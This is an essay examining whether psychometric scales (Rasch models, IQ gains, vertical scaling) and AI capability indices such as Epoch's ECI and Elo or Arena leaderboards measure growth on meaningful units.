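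In *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004) argue against Michell using the link between item response models and conjoint measurement. They concede that his objection applies to classical test theory, which works with total scores and which they call untestable. But researchers do test item response models and often reject them. These tests can't isolate the assumption that ability is a quantity, because they also test the assumed curve and the assumption that the items measure a single ability. Borsboom and Mellenbergh consider this normal, since scientists never test a hypothesis entirely on its own.

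Michell gives little weight to a good fit, because test makers discard questions that don't fit and, with enough effort, can find questions to suit any model. Ballou agrees that the remaining questions are a selected part of reality. *The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics* (2008), a reply to another critic, argues that fitting the model does not automatically establish a conjoint scale, though in principle it could. Checking the conditions directly takes a lot of data. In simulations, *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples* found that one such check had little power to detect violations with 250 test-takers.

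A stranger objection is that the model's distance between two pupils depends on how much chance affects their answers. Suppose that two pupils have success rates of 73 and 27 percent on a question. The model puts them two units apart. If a quieter room reduces careless mistakes and lucky guesses, so that their rates become 88 and 12 percent, the model puts them four units apart, although neither has learned anything. If all the chance disappears, the abler pupil always succeeds and the other always fails, so the results show who is better but not by how much.

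Better observation normally makes a measurement more precise, but here perfect observation would leave only a ranking. Michell compares this to planets that vanish when the haze in front of a star clears, which would make one suspect that the haze had produced them.

Sijtsma and Emons, in *Separating models, ideas, and data to avoid a paradox*, deny that there is a paradox because they think the debate mixes up formal models, ideas about how people answer questions, and the resulting data. Michell (2014), in *The Rasch paradox, conjoint measurement, and psychometrics*, maintains that the paradox is genuine. It does seem less damaging if chance is part of ability, so that being good at algebra partly means getting it right more reliably. But the quiet room example is still a problem for anyone measuring growth, because if test-takers become more consistent between two dates, the unit changes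 along with whatever else has changed.

### Rising scores across generations

Performance on IQ tests has risen for most of the past century, the most famous case of apparent growth in human intelligence. Reported scores don't show the rise because publishers reset the average to 100 whenever they draw a new reference sample. The researcher James Flynn found it by comparing the same people's results on old and new tests. Americans gained about 14 points between 1932 and 1978, or about 3 points a decade. Dutch conscripts gained about 20 points between 1952 and 1982 on a test of abstract patterns.

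At 3 points a decade, the average person of 1900 would have an IQ of about 70 by the standards of 2000, which is near the usual threshold for intellectual disability. Flynn thought this absurd and concluded that the tests measure something only loosely connected with intelligence. The gains were also uneven. Between 1947 and 2002, American children gained about 24 points on the Wechsler subtest in which they say what two things have in common, but only about 2 on the arithmetic subtest.

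Psychologists can check whether scores from different generations measure the same thing, a property called measurement invariance. If they do, two people with the same underlying ability should expect the same score on every part of the test, whichever generation they belong to. A rise in ability should then lift each part's score in proportion to how much that part depends on ability. In 2004 Jelte Wicherts and colleagues made five comparisons between generations in the Netherlands, Denmark and Estonia, and found that measurement invariance did not hold. At least some of the gain came from changes specific to certain parts of the tests, such as greater familiarity with a type of puzzle. People did get better at the tests, but the scores can't be used to calculate a growth rate of intelligence.

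Even if the tests had passed, the size of the rise would depend on the reference sample, because an IQ point is one fifteenth of that sample's standard deviation. If the standard deviation had been 20 percent larger, the same improvement would have been 2.5 points a decade instead of 3.

### Do children become more alike at school?

Children's ability grows, and schools have tested it very widely. A six-year-old and a sixteen-year-old can't usefully take the same test, so publishers give some of the same questions to neighbouring grades and use them to join the tests into one long scale. Publishers have used two main methods for this process, called vertical scaling, and the results were opposite. With one method, the spread of ability within a grade grew as children got older, and with the other it shrank.

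The psychologist L. L. Thurstone introduced the older method in 1925. As Briggs explains in *Vertical Scaling and Growth Using mirt*, it assumes that ability follows a bell curve within each grade. It then uses the percentage of students in each grade who answer the same question correctly to work out how far apart the grades are in ability and how their spreads compare. Item response methods instead assume that a person's chance of answering a question correctly rises with ability along a particular curve.

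How the spread of test scores changes with age depends heavily on the assumptions used to scale them. According to *Variance in Mathematics and Reading across Grades*, Clifford Woody assumed in 1916 that the spread on a set of arithmetic tests was the same in every grade. Thurstone reanalysed the same data in 1928 and reported a "striking increase" in the spread across grades. *Item Response Theory, Vertical Scaling, and Something's Awry* (Clemans, 1993) describes a widely used series of reading tests on which the spread grew with age while the publisher used Thurstone's method. After the publisher switched to item response theory, the spread was greatest in the first grade and shrank in later grades.

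Ballou reprints an example that Wendy Yen published in 1986. It comes from the Comprehensive Test of Basic Skills (CTBS), whose publisher had switched to item response theory in 1981. The table also shows Ballou's figures for tests by the Northwest Evaluation Association (NWEA) in 2005. The two sets of figures use different units, so only changes within a row are comparable.

| Test | Standard deviation, lowest to highest grade | Average yearly gain, earliest to latest |
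|---|---|---|
| CTBS reading, grades 1 to 12 | 85 to 55 | 91 to 5 |
| CTBS mathematics, grades 1 to 12 | 158 to 20 | 186 to 0 |
| NWEA reading, grades 2 to 9 | 16.2 to 15.3 | 14.7 to 1.9 |
| NWEA mathematics, grades 2 to 9 | 11.8 to 17.4 | 14.0 to 2.4 |

On the CTBS scale, first-graders differ from one another in mathematics almost eight times as much as twelfth-graders do, which few teachers would believe. Many psychometricians treated this narrowing of the spread in later grades as a technical fault, and Yen's *Increasing Item Complexity* examined whether the greater complexity of harder questions could cause it. The NWEA tests avoid one possible fault, errors in joining separate tests, because a computer picks every child's questions from a single bank. On these tests the narrowing mostly disappears, and in mathematics the spread widens, but the yearly gains still fall steeply.

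Ballou shows that whether older children are really learning less depends heavily on what "more mathematics" means. Suppose one pupil can answer two of seven questions about simple addition and subtraction, and another can answer two of seven about fractions, polynomials and solid geometry. Under the Rasch model, both need the same increase in ability to answer all seven. Ballou asked 108 staff and graduate students in an education school which pupil would have to learn more to do so. Only 15 said both would have to learn the same amount, while 47 chose the second pupil, 13 chose the first, and 33 said there was no determinate answer.

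Some schools avoid the issue by reporting grade equivalents, which label each level of performance with the grade whose average pupil reaches it. Labelling levels with dates in this way guarantees that the average child progresses by exactly one grade per year, but it also makes the spread between children grow sharply in later grades. In the NWEA reading figures, a second-grader one standard deviation above average reads about as well as the average third-grader, while a sixth-grader one standard deviation above average is ahead of the average ninth-grader. Yet the spread in NWEA points is slightly smaller in sixth grade than in second. *Grade equivalent and IRT Representations of Growth* derives the general result that if average growth slows and the spread on the item response scale stays constant, the spread in grade equivalents rises markedly.

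Even within the Rasch model, the rate of growth depends on choices unrelated to the children tested. *Growth across Grades and Common Item Grade Alignment in Vertical Scaling* found that, in mathematics tests for grades 3 to 7, yearly gains looked much larger when the questions shared between grades came from the upper grade than when they came from the lower one.

Ballou also rescaled mathematics scores from 98,760 pupils, using a slightly curved function chosen to make the average gain about the same in every grade. On the original scale, a pupil at the 90th percentile had to gain 0.95 times as much as one at the 10th to keep the same rank between second and third grade, compared with 7.9 times as much on the new scale. Ballou doubts that many researchers would call the new scale grotesque.

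## Item response theory and single-number indices of AI capability

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, finds that models tend to outgrow a benchmark within one to three years, so a longer record of progress has to combine easy old tests with hard new ones. Publishers faced the same problem when they joined school tests into one long scale.

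### Why percentages make a poor growth scale

A benchmark score has a true zero if it is only a count of tasks solved, and forty correct answers are twice as many as twenty. Problems arise when the count is used to measure ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that the first GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. Two models of very different ability can also both score close to 100 percent on an easy benchmark. Gains have to shrink as scores approach the ceiling, so a flattening curve on an old benchmark is weak evidence that AI progress is slowing.

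On a test with four options per question, a model that knows nothing scores about 25 percent by guessing. A rise from 30 to 40 percent therefore increases the raw score by a third but triples the margin over guessing, from 5 points to 15.

Between a benchmark's floor and ceiling, a point can represent very different amounts of ability. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 mini scores 78 percent on a set of practice papers for an American mathematics competition and 19 percent on FrontierMath. If a benchmark combined the two sets, their proportions could determine whether scores rose quickly or slowly. How much a point matters also depends on the use. Lewis suggests that the last fraction of a percent may matter most for an autopilot, while even a low success rate could be transformative for scientific breakthroughs.

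### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks together

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each AI model a single score inferred from many benchmarks. It uses the method of Ho and colleagues, who treat a whole benchmark as if it were one test question and assume that a model's score on it is

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. This is the Rasch model, with its logistic curve σ, plus a slope that sets how fast scores change around the 50 percent mark. Epoch AI illustrates this with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, which both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the current index.

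| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

C, D and α are all unknown, so a program estimates them together. In the original version, it starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to minimize the squared errors in the predicted scores, with a mild penalty on large values. It doesn't use release dates or computing power. Models that were tested on several benchmarks let the program compare the difficulty of those benchmarks. If the same models score around 90 percent on one benchmark and 20 percent on another, the second is harder, and the program can then compare an old model tested only on the easy benchmark with a new one tested only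 on the hard one.

The original data set had 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores, covering about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Ho and colleagues had already dropped every model with results on three or fewer benchmarks. The program estimated 253 numbers from these scores, an average of about five scores per number.

Those scores cannot determine the scale's zero or unit, because adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves C − D unchanged, and doubling them all while halving every slope leaves α(C − D) unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore set both by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The current index instead sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

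This makes the index an interval scale at best, so percentage differences between scores are as arbitrary as they are for IQ. GPT-5 scores 35 percent higher than the later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the paper's scale, but 15 percent higher on the current one. Epoch AI therefore tells readers to ignore absolute values and absolute slopes, and to treat a change in slope as a sign of faster or slower progress.

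### The curve sets the distances

Suppose that three models score 27, 50 and 88 percent on a benchmark with a slope of 1. Solving the equation for capability gives

C − D = ln(score/(1 − score))/α,

which puts the models at about −1, 0 and 2. The second gap is twice the first. With the slopes in the table above, the gaps would be about 12 and 25 ECI points on WeirdML, or 5 and 9 on ARC-AGI.

The ratio of two to one comes from assuming a logistic link function, the curve that turns the gap between ability and difficulty into a chance of success. If scores rose in a straight line with capability, the gaps would be 23 and 38 points, a ratio of about 1.7. The choice of link function matters more near the ends of the range. The table shows what three link functions imply about a developer whose models score 50, 90 and 99 percent in successive years.

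| Link function | Gain from 50% to 90% | Gain from 90% to 99% | Second gain divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 2.20 | 2.40 | 1.09 |
| Cumulative normal | 1.28 | 1.04 | 0.82 |
| Straight line | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.23 |

Progress speeds up slightly on the logistic curve and slows down on the other two. Psychometricians use both the logistic curve and the cumulative normal, which is the running total of a bell curve. When one is rescaled to match the other, the two never differ by more than about one percentage point, so telling them apart would take an enormous amount of data.

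Ho and colleagues tested an alternative to the logistic curve, a straight line that stops at 0 and 100 percent. They refitted the index with this line and compared the two using ten-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back a tenth of the scores and predicts them from the rest. The clipped line explained 86.8 percent of the variation and the logistic curve 86.4 percent, both with typical errors of about 10 percentage points. The AIC, a separate criterion for comparing fits, favoured the logistic curve. Ho and colleagues conclude that the two do about equally well, so the benchmark data don't determine which distances are right.

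Perfect scores are hard to handle because no finite capability gives a score of 100 percent on the logistic curve. In 2026, Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian version of the index, which gives a range of plausible values for each model. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says the change gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. This version replaces any score above 99.9 percent with 99.9 percent. On a logistic curve with a slope of 1, a score of 99.9 percent corresponds to a capability 6.9 units above the benchmark's difficulty, while a score of 99 percent corresponds to one 4.6 units above it. The index is therefore sensitive to the choice of cutoff, as Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*.

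Lewis regards the choice of link function as a fairly minor problem on its own. It can change the gap between two neighbouring models but not the broad shape of the chart, since most models have some scores in the middle of the range, where the curves are all nearly straight. Lewis also finds that ECI scores have a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' ranks. This is reassuring about the order of the models, but much less so about the distances between them. The steps in a ranking depend on how often companies release models, so a company that split one large advance into a hundred small releases would seem to produce a burst of progress. Ranks are therefore a bad scale for measuring growth, yet a chart of them looks almost the same as a chart of the ECI.

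Many people found GPT-5 a smaller advance on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. In a version of the fit that includes older models, Ho and colleagues score GPT-3 at 1.01, GPT-4 at 1.62 and GPT-5 at 2.61. They suggest that the later jump was possibly twice as large as the earlier one, though these scores give a ratio of about 1.6. They add that their estimates for early models are unreliable, and that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 may have made the final step feel small to users. But the public impression could also be right on another scale. The earlier jump would be larger if a unit below GPT-4 represented more than 1.6 times as much progress as a unit above it.

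### Curves of any shape, or curves with one slope

The ECI lets benchmarks differ in difficulty and slope, but assumes that their curves all have the same basic shape. Within each benchmark, it therefore treats a rise from 50 to 73 percent as the same amount of progress as a rise from 88 to 95 percent. There is no strong reason to expect every benchmark to fit this shape. The curve for a benchmark with fifty easy questions and fifty very hard ones would climb to 50 percent, level off, and climb again only at much higher capability.

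Mokken scaling drops the assumption of logistic curves and requires only that better models tend to score higher. The data then support only an ordering of models, not an interval scale. Suppose each benchmark b has its own rising curve g_b, so that a model with capability C has expected score g_b(C). We can relabel capability with any increasing function f and replace each curve g_b(x) with g_b(f⁻¹(x)) without changing any predicted score, because the new curve undoes the relabelling. Requiring logistic curves rules out most such relabellings, because the new curves would no longer be logistic.

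The opposite choice is to require equal slopes, which gives the Rasch model. One unit of capability then multiplies an AI model's odds of success by the same factor on every question, however hard. With the ECI, the factor depends on the test. Ten ECI points multiply the odds by about 2.2 on WeirdML and by about 8.2 on ARC-AGI.

*Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) applies the Rasch model to language models in order to test them with fewer questions. On a data set of online comments, the Rasch abilities had a correlation of 0.99 with average scores and ranked the models identically. The rankings must match when every model answers the same questions, because the Rasch estimate of ability then depends only on the number of correct answers. Unlike an average score, Rasch ability has a unit defined by the odds of a correct answer.

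Lewis grants that someone might, with great effort, assemble AI benchmarks with nearly equal slopes and so obtain a proper interval scale. But the scale would measure how strongly a model tends to answer benchmark questions correctly. Mathematical ability needn't increase in proportion to the ability to answer mathematics questions, so one would still have to argue that the scale has construct validity.

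### Epoch's case for equal steps

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear. In theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. Epoch AI adds that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points, and gives the example that 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the METR time horizon when the index launched. (The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50 percent. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.)

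The best argument for the index is its predictive power. One capability number per model and two numbers per benchmark explain most of the variation in held-out scores. Ho and colleagues also checked the index against time horizons, which were not used in the fit. They fitted a linear relation between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60 percent of the models, then tested it on the rest. It explained 85 percent of the variation, compared with 75 percent for a similar relation using only GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The median for such single-benchmark relations was 62 percent across the 18 benchmarks with enough data.

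The trend is also remarkably straight. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, and when Ho and colleagues repeatedly dropped random benchmarks, 95 percent of the estimates lay between 0.43 and 0.64. One would not expect a straight line from a scale with arbitrary distances, since the program was not given any dates.

These results show that the index captures something real and stable, but they don't show that its steps are equal steps of capability. The relation with time horizons is

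time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58).

On the fitted line between C and the logarithm of task length, the rise from 1.60 for GPT-4 to 2.65 for GPT-5 corresponds to a 48-fold increase in task length. Someone could just as well define capability as e^(3.69C), which is proportional to task length. This quantity predicts everything that C predicts, but for the best models it grows 7.6-fold each year, while C rises by 0.55. The linear fit therefore can't establish whether C or e^(3.69C) is the right measure of capability.

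Even the straight line may be only approximate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) fits an item response model with a flexible curve in place of the line to the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty for AI hardly rises as human working time goes from 2 to 30 minutes, but elsewhere it rises almost in proportion to the logarithm of the time. Difficulty therefore increases much less between 3-minute and 30-minute tasks than between 30-minute and 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases in time.

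### Benchmarks that follow the models

Lewis's main objection is that the trend could be straight even if progress weren't, because benchmarks change in response to the models they measure. People design benchmarks to separate the models of their day and slightly better ones. A test that every model fails or every model passes is of little use, so its makers adjust the difficulty, and evaluators stop running it when it is too easy.

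Suppose AI progress is slowing, and each new benchmark covers a narrower range of true ability than the last. Models would still move from low scores to high ones on each benchmark in about the same time, and the chart could look steady. It could also look steady if progress were accelerating and each new benchmark covered a wider range. The fitted slopes are meant to correct for this, because a benchmark that covers a narrow range has a steep slope. But the correction relies on accurate slopes and on all the curves having the same shape. If a benchmark's true slope is 0.2 and the estimate is 0.1, ten points of progress will show up as twenty.

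Lewis finds that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones, or about twice as steep without the mathematical penalty that pulls the slopes together. Many of the newer benchmarks test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived at about the same time and are strong in these areas. Lewis suggests that the direction of "general capability" may have shifted towards their strengths, which would explain some of the faster rise that Epoch AI reports for reasoning models (14 points a year, against 6 for other models). Lewis calls the evidence for this far from conclusive.

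Ho and colleagues tested for a related problem, companies training their models to do well on particular benchmarks. They compared benchmarks that leading developers report in their announcements with benchmarks that they don't. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported ones, about a fifth of a year's progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is a useful check on gaming, but it doesn't address Lewis's argument, which holds even if no company games benchmarks, as long as honest test makers want their tests to be informative.

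Ho and colleagues simulated models whose rate of capability growth suddenly doubled. The method usually detected the change within two to three months, but it also falsely detected an acceleration in 38 percent of simulations without one. Benchmark difficulty in the simulations rose at a constant rate regardless of how fast the models improved. Real test makers would probably respond to a sudden acceleration by writing harder tests, and the simulations do not cover that case.

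The ECI also uses much less data than tests of human ability do. Lewis contrasts the hundreds of questions and thousands of test-takers in a human test with the ECI's roughly 50 benchmarks and 200 models. Ho and colleagues use average scores for whole benchmarks because many developers don't publish results for individual questions. They acknowledge the odd consequence that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, even though the models had answered the same questions.

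### One dimension or several

The ECI also assumes that one number can describe a model. This assumption holds up fairly well, since models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, much as people do on different mental tests. The exceptions differ by developer. Anthropic's Claude models do better than the index predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models do better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI in which two components explain most of the variation in scores. One is close to the ECI, and Burnham called the other "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

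Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. It gives the example of a model with a general score of 155 that does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model scoring 160. The growth rate of "capability" therefore depends on how many mathematics benchmarks the general index includes.

*BenchMIRT*, a method that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) published in September 2026, analyses how 100 language models did on more than 34,000 individual questions from 16 benchmarks and lets each question depend on several abilities. Two dimensions appeared every time Ai2 repeated the analysis, and they corresponded to general reasoning and safety. A safety dimension was to be expected, because ten of the benchmarks came from a safety suite. However, some benchmarks didn't measure what their labels suggest. Scores on BBQ, a test of social bias,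 depended much more on reasoning than on safety. Better reasoners got lower scores on WMDP, which tests dangerous knowledge and gives higher scores to models that lack it.

A strong common factor also depends on the group of test-takers. Lewis expects that the ECI's benchmarks would be rather bad at measuring differences between people, and that IQ tests would be rather bad at measuring differences between AI models. AI models are similar enough to one another to be placed on a single axis, and so are people, but the two axes match poorly.

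Others have built indices for narrower purposes. Anthropic has its own version of the ECI, the AECI, on which METR estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR also has a capability index, the MCI, which appears in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. Deciding what a test should contain is easier if it only has to represent AI research than if it has to represent intelligence in general, but narrowing the subject doesn't give the index a unit of measurement.

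## Elo ratings and the odds of winning

Games seem to offer the unit that capability indices lack, because the odds of winning mean the same thing at every level of play. The physicist Arpad Elo built a rating system for chess on this idea around 1960, and AI researchers now apply versions of it to chess programs, Go programs and chatbots. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the system expects A to score

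1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. Players with equal ratings expect 50 percent. A lead of 100 points gives 64 percent, a lead of 200 gives 76 percent, and a lead of 400 gives 91 percent, or odds of ten to one. After each game, the system adds a multiple of the difference between the actual and expected scores. If the multiple is 20, a player who expected 0.64 and won gains 7.2 points.

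Elo's formula is a version of a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the Bradley-Terry model, each player has a strength s, which is a positive number, and A's odds of beating B are s_A/s_B. A player of strength 3 beats a player of strength 1 in three games out of four. An Elo rating is the logarithm of this strength:

R = 400·log₁₀(s) + a constant.

### One record, three curves

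Adding 1,000 points to every rating doesn't change the predictions, because the formula uses only the differences between ratings. Ratings therefore form an interval scale if the model holds. Multiplying every strength by the same number doesn't change the predictions either. Lewis points out that strengths also have a true zero, which is the strength of a player who loses every game. Strengths therefore form a ratio scale, and doubling a player's strength doubles the player's odds against every opponent.

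Suppose the best program gains 50 points a year. Its rating rises in a straight line, while its strength grows by a factor of 10^(50/400), or about 1.33, each year.

| Year | Rating | Strength | Expected score against the year-0 program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2000 | 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 2400 | 10 | 90.9% |
| 16 | 2800 | 100 | 99.0% |
| 24 | 3200 | 1,000 | 99.9% |

Progress is linear in the second column, exponential in the third and almost zero in the fourth, although all three columns describe the same games.

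The ratio scale doesn't determine which curve is right, because its exponent is a convention, as in classical physics. If we squared every strength and took the odds to be the square root of the ratio of strengths, strength would grow by 78 percent a year instead of 33 percent.

The relative growth rate of strength is the yearly rating gain multiplied by a constant (ln 10/400, about 0.0058). Strength therefore grows faster than exponentially if and only if the yearly rating gain is increasing.

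### Sixty years of chess and Go programs

The best-known data are in Thompson, Ge and Manso's *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022). They collected ratings and computing power for 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019, as the programs went from novice to superhuman play. The programs' computing power grew by 38 percent a year. They also collected ratings for Go programs from the 1970s on, and compared them with computing power from 1990, when it was doubling every year. The rows on strength are their results converted with the Bradley-Terry formula.

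| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain in rating per year | 37.6 points | 84 points |
| The same gain as growth in strength | 24% | 62% |
| Gain in rating from 10 times the computing power | 242 points | 246 points |
| The same gain as a multiple of strength | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Variation in ratings that computing power explains | 88% | 49% |

Thompson and colleagues conclude that linear improvement takes exponential growth in computing power, and they contrast this with the power laws that economists usually assume. Thorstad uses their result as an objection to the singularity hypothesis. But the result depends on measuring improvement on a logarithmic scale, as Elo ratings do. If tenfold computing power multiplies strength by four, strength grows as computing power raised to about 0.6, which is a power law. Returns still diminish, since doubling computing power multiplies strength by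 only about 1.5.

The straight lines also fit only roughly. Programs typically fall about 180 points from the fitted line in chess and about 400 points in Go, and a 400-point error changes the odds of winning by a factor of ten. The chess data switch from games against humans to games between computers in 2006. For Go, Thompson and colleagues worked out each program's rank from its opponent's rank and the number of handicap stones, then converted ranks to ratings with the European Go Federation's table, so the spacing of the Go scale comes partly from that table.

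### Do the odds add up?

A sixty-year growth curve compares programs that never played each other, so it relies on the Elo model's assumption that rating differences add. If A is 100 points above B, and B is 100 points above C, then A must be 200 points above C and be expected to score 76 percent against it.

This rule fails when players beat each other in a cycle. Suppose that A beats B in three games out of four, B beats C equally often, and C beats A equally often. If every pair plays the same number of games, the fitted ratings are all equal and predict a 50 percent chance of winning for every match. If C, B and A were successive versions of a program, and its developer tested each version only against the previous one, the rating would rise by 191 points per release even though the third version usually loses to the first. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives the general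 condition, which is that ratings can reproduce every pair's odds exactly only if the logarithms of the odds sum to zero around every cycle of players.

*On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) uses a family of three-player games to show that Elo ratings can rank players in the wrong order even without cycles. Suppose player 1 beats each of the others 55 percent of the time, and player 2 beats player 3 95 percent of the time. Player 1 is the best by any ordinary standard, since nobody beats player 1 more often than not. But if every pair plays equally often, player 2 wins more games in total, and Elo ranks player 2 first.

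Bertrand and colleagues propose giving each player two numbers, a strength and a "consistency" that sets how reliably the player beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones. Elo's model is the special case in which all players are equally consistent. The researchers hid a fifth of the pairings in a range of games and predicted the hidden results. Their method did better than Elo on average, and improved on it most in games with many cycles, such as a simplified form of poker.

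The data on human play came from 4.7 million chess games on the website Lichess and 1.7 million games of StarCraft II, a strategy video game. Both games came out as transitive, chess more clearly, meaning that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C. This supports ranking players, but it is weaker support for measuring growth rates, because a transitive game needn't be additive. The chess data also covered only strong players, so they provide little evidence about whether rating differences add up across the thousands of points that separate the programs of 1957 from those of today.

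### Draws, luck and perfect play

Lewis notes that the best chess engines almost never make the clear mistakes that lose games, so most games between them are draws. Suppose the stronger of two engines wins one game in a hundred and draws the rest. Its score of 50.5 percent puts it 3 Elo points ahead. If we ignore the draws, its score is 100 percent, which doesn't correspond to any finite lead. Organisers reduce the number of draws by starting engine games from unbalanced positions in which one side has a moderate advantage. If the stronger engine scores 60 percent from those positions, it is 70 points ahead. Lewis asks whether such tournaments reveal a further part of chess skill or whether the engines are no longer really playing chess, since neither would have reached those positions from the normal start.

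Perfect play limits how high ratings can go. Two careful players of noughts and crosses always draw, and more intelligence would not help either of them do better against the other. Chess ratings could level off for the same reason, which would show only that the game left no room for better play.

As in the Rasch model, the rating gap between two players also depends on how much the contest leaves to chance, so a point in one game has no fixed value in another. Someone who wins 60 percent of single games wins 71 percent of best-of-seven matches. This player is 70 points ahead of the opponent if we count games and 156 points ahead if we count matches. Lewis similarly observes that the stronger player wins more reliably in tennis than the stronger team does in football.

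### Chatbot leaderboards

On the website Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, people type a request, read answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. Arena fits the Bradley-Terry model to the votes, so an AI model that leads another by 100 points is expected to win about 64 percent of the votes between them. People tend to prefer longer answers with more formatting. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), Arena's default ranking has corrected for such differences in style since May 2025. A chart that joins the default scores from before and after that date therefore mixes two quantities.

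A single number per model fits the votes fairly well. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* analyses 15,001 decisive votes and finds that cycles account for 4.2 percent of the variation in the log-odds, versus the 2.5 percent expected by chance. The difference is statistically significant, but counting ties as half wins raises the p-value to 0.06.

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found a more systematic failure in 1.8 million votes. When two versions of the same model compete, the log-odds of the higher-rated one winning are 1.37 times what the ratings imply. For models of different sizes from the same generation, the factor is 1.26. Llama 3 70B beat its smaller sibling Llama 3 8B in 64.7 percent of their decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3 percent. That is a gap of 105 Elo points head to head, compared with 73 through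 other opponents. Correcting for this hardly changes the order of the leaderboard, but it matters more for measuring growth, because a company that tests each new version against its predecessor will tend to measure faster progress than one that tests both against rivals.

Even if the odds are consistent with each other, a rating doesn't measure whether the answers are good. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, follow the votes from May 2023 to August 2024, when voters could also vote that both answers were bad. The average rating of the models on the site rose by 245 points, enough for a typical late model to score about 78 percent against a typical early one. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes was 19.4 percent at the start and 20.6 percent at the end.

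Chen and colleagues attribute this to rising standards. Between the same two unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The rise persisted when they compared each voter's votes only with that voter's earlier ones, and when they controlled for the measured difficulty of the requests. Voters' choice of the better answer was much more stable, since the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend in 2024. This supports using comparisons to track progress, but it also means that ratings can rise steadily while users are no more satisfied than before.

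Recent gains in the top score look small. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on the rankings, gave a top score of 1507 in early September 2026, with the top ten within 30 points. By late November, IT之家 listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1527. A 20-point lead corresponds to winning about 53 percent of votes.

AI can still be improving substantially when Elo gains are small, because an improvement changes the ratings less when more requests are easy enough for every good model to handle. Suppose a new model gives better answers to hard requests and wins 90 percent of the votes on them, a lead of 382 points. If half of all requests are so easy that both models answer them perfectly, voters split evenly on those, and the new model wins 70 percent of the votes overall, which reduces its lead to 147 points.

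The order of the models also depends on what people ask them to do. 杨 (2026), in *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三*, reports that Gemini 4 Argon came second on Arena's text leaderboard in November but eleventh on its leaderboard for agents, which carry out tasks for users. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the agent leaderboard but came seventh on the text one. Souissi (2026), in *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus*, finds that OpenAI's models do better on standardised tests than on measures of people's preferences.

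Companies can also raise their ratings without making their models generally better. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies tested many versions privately and published only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. To see how much luck could contribute, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069. They also replaced 70 percent of a model's fine-tuning data with data from Arena. Its win rate on a test built from Arena requests rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, a gain of about 200 rating points, but its performance on other tasks improved little.

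*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive typical users find the answers. That is probably too harsh, since Bakshi and colleagues note that Arena's founders found its votes agreed with expert judgements. But voters can only reward qualities they notice. If two proofs look equally convincing and only one is correct, most voters will miss the difference.

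### Work without an opponent

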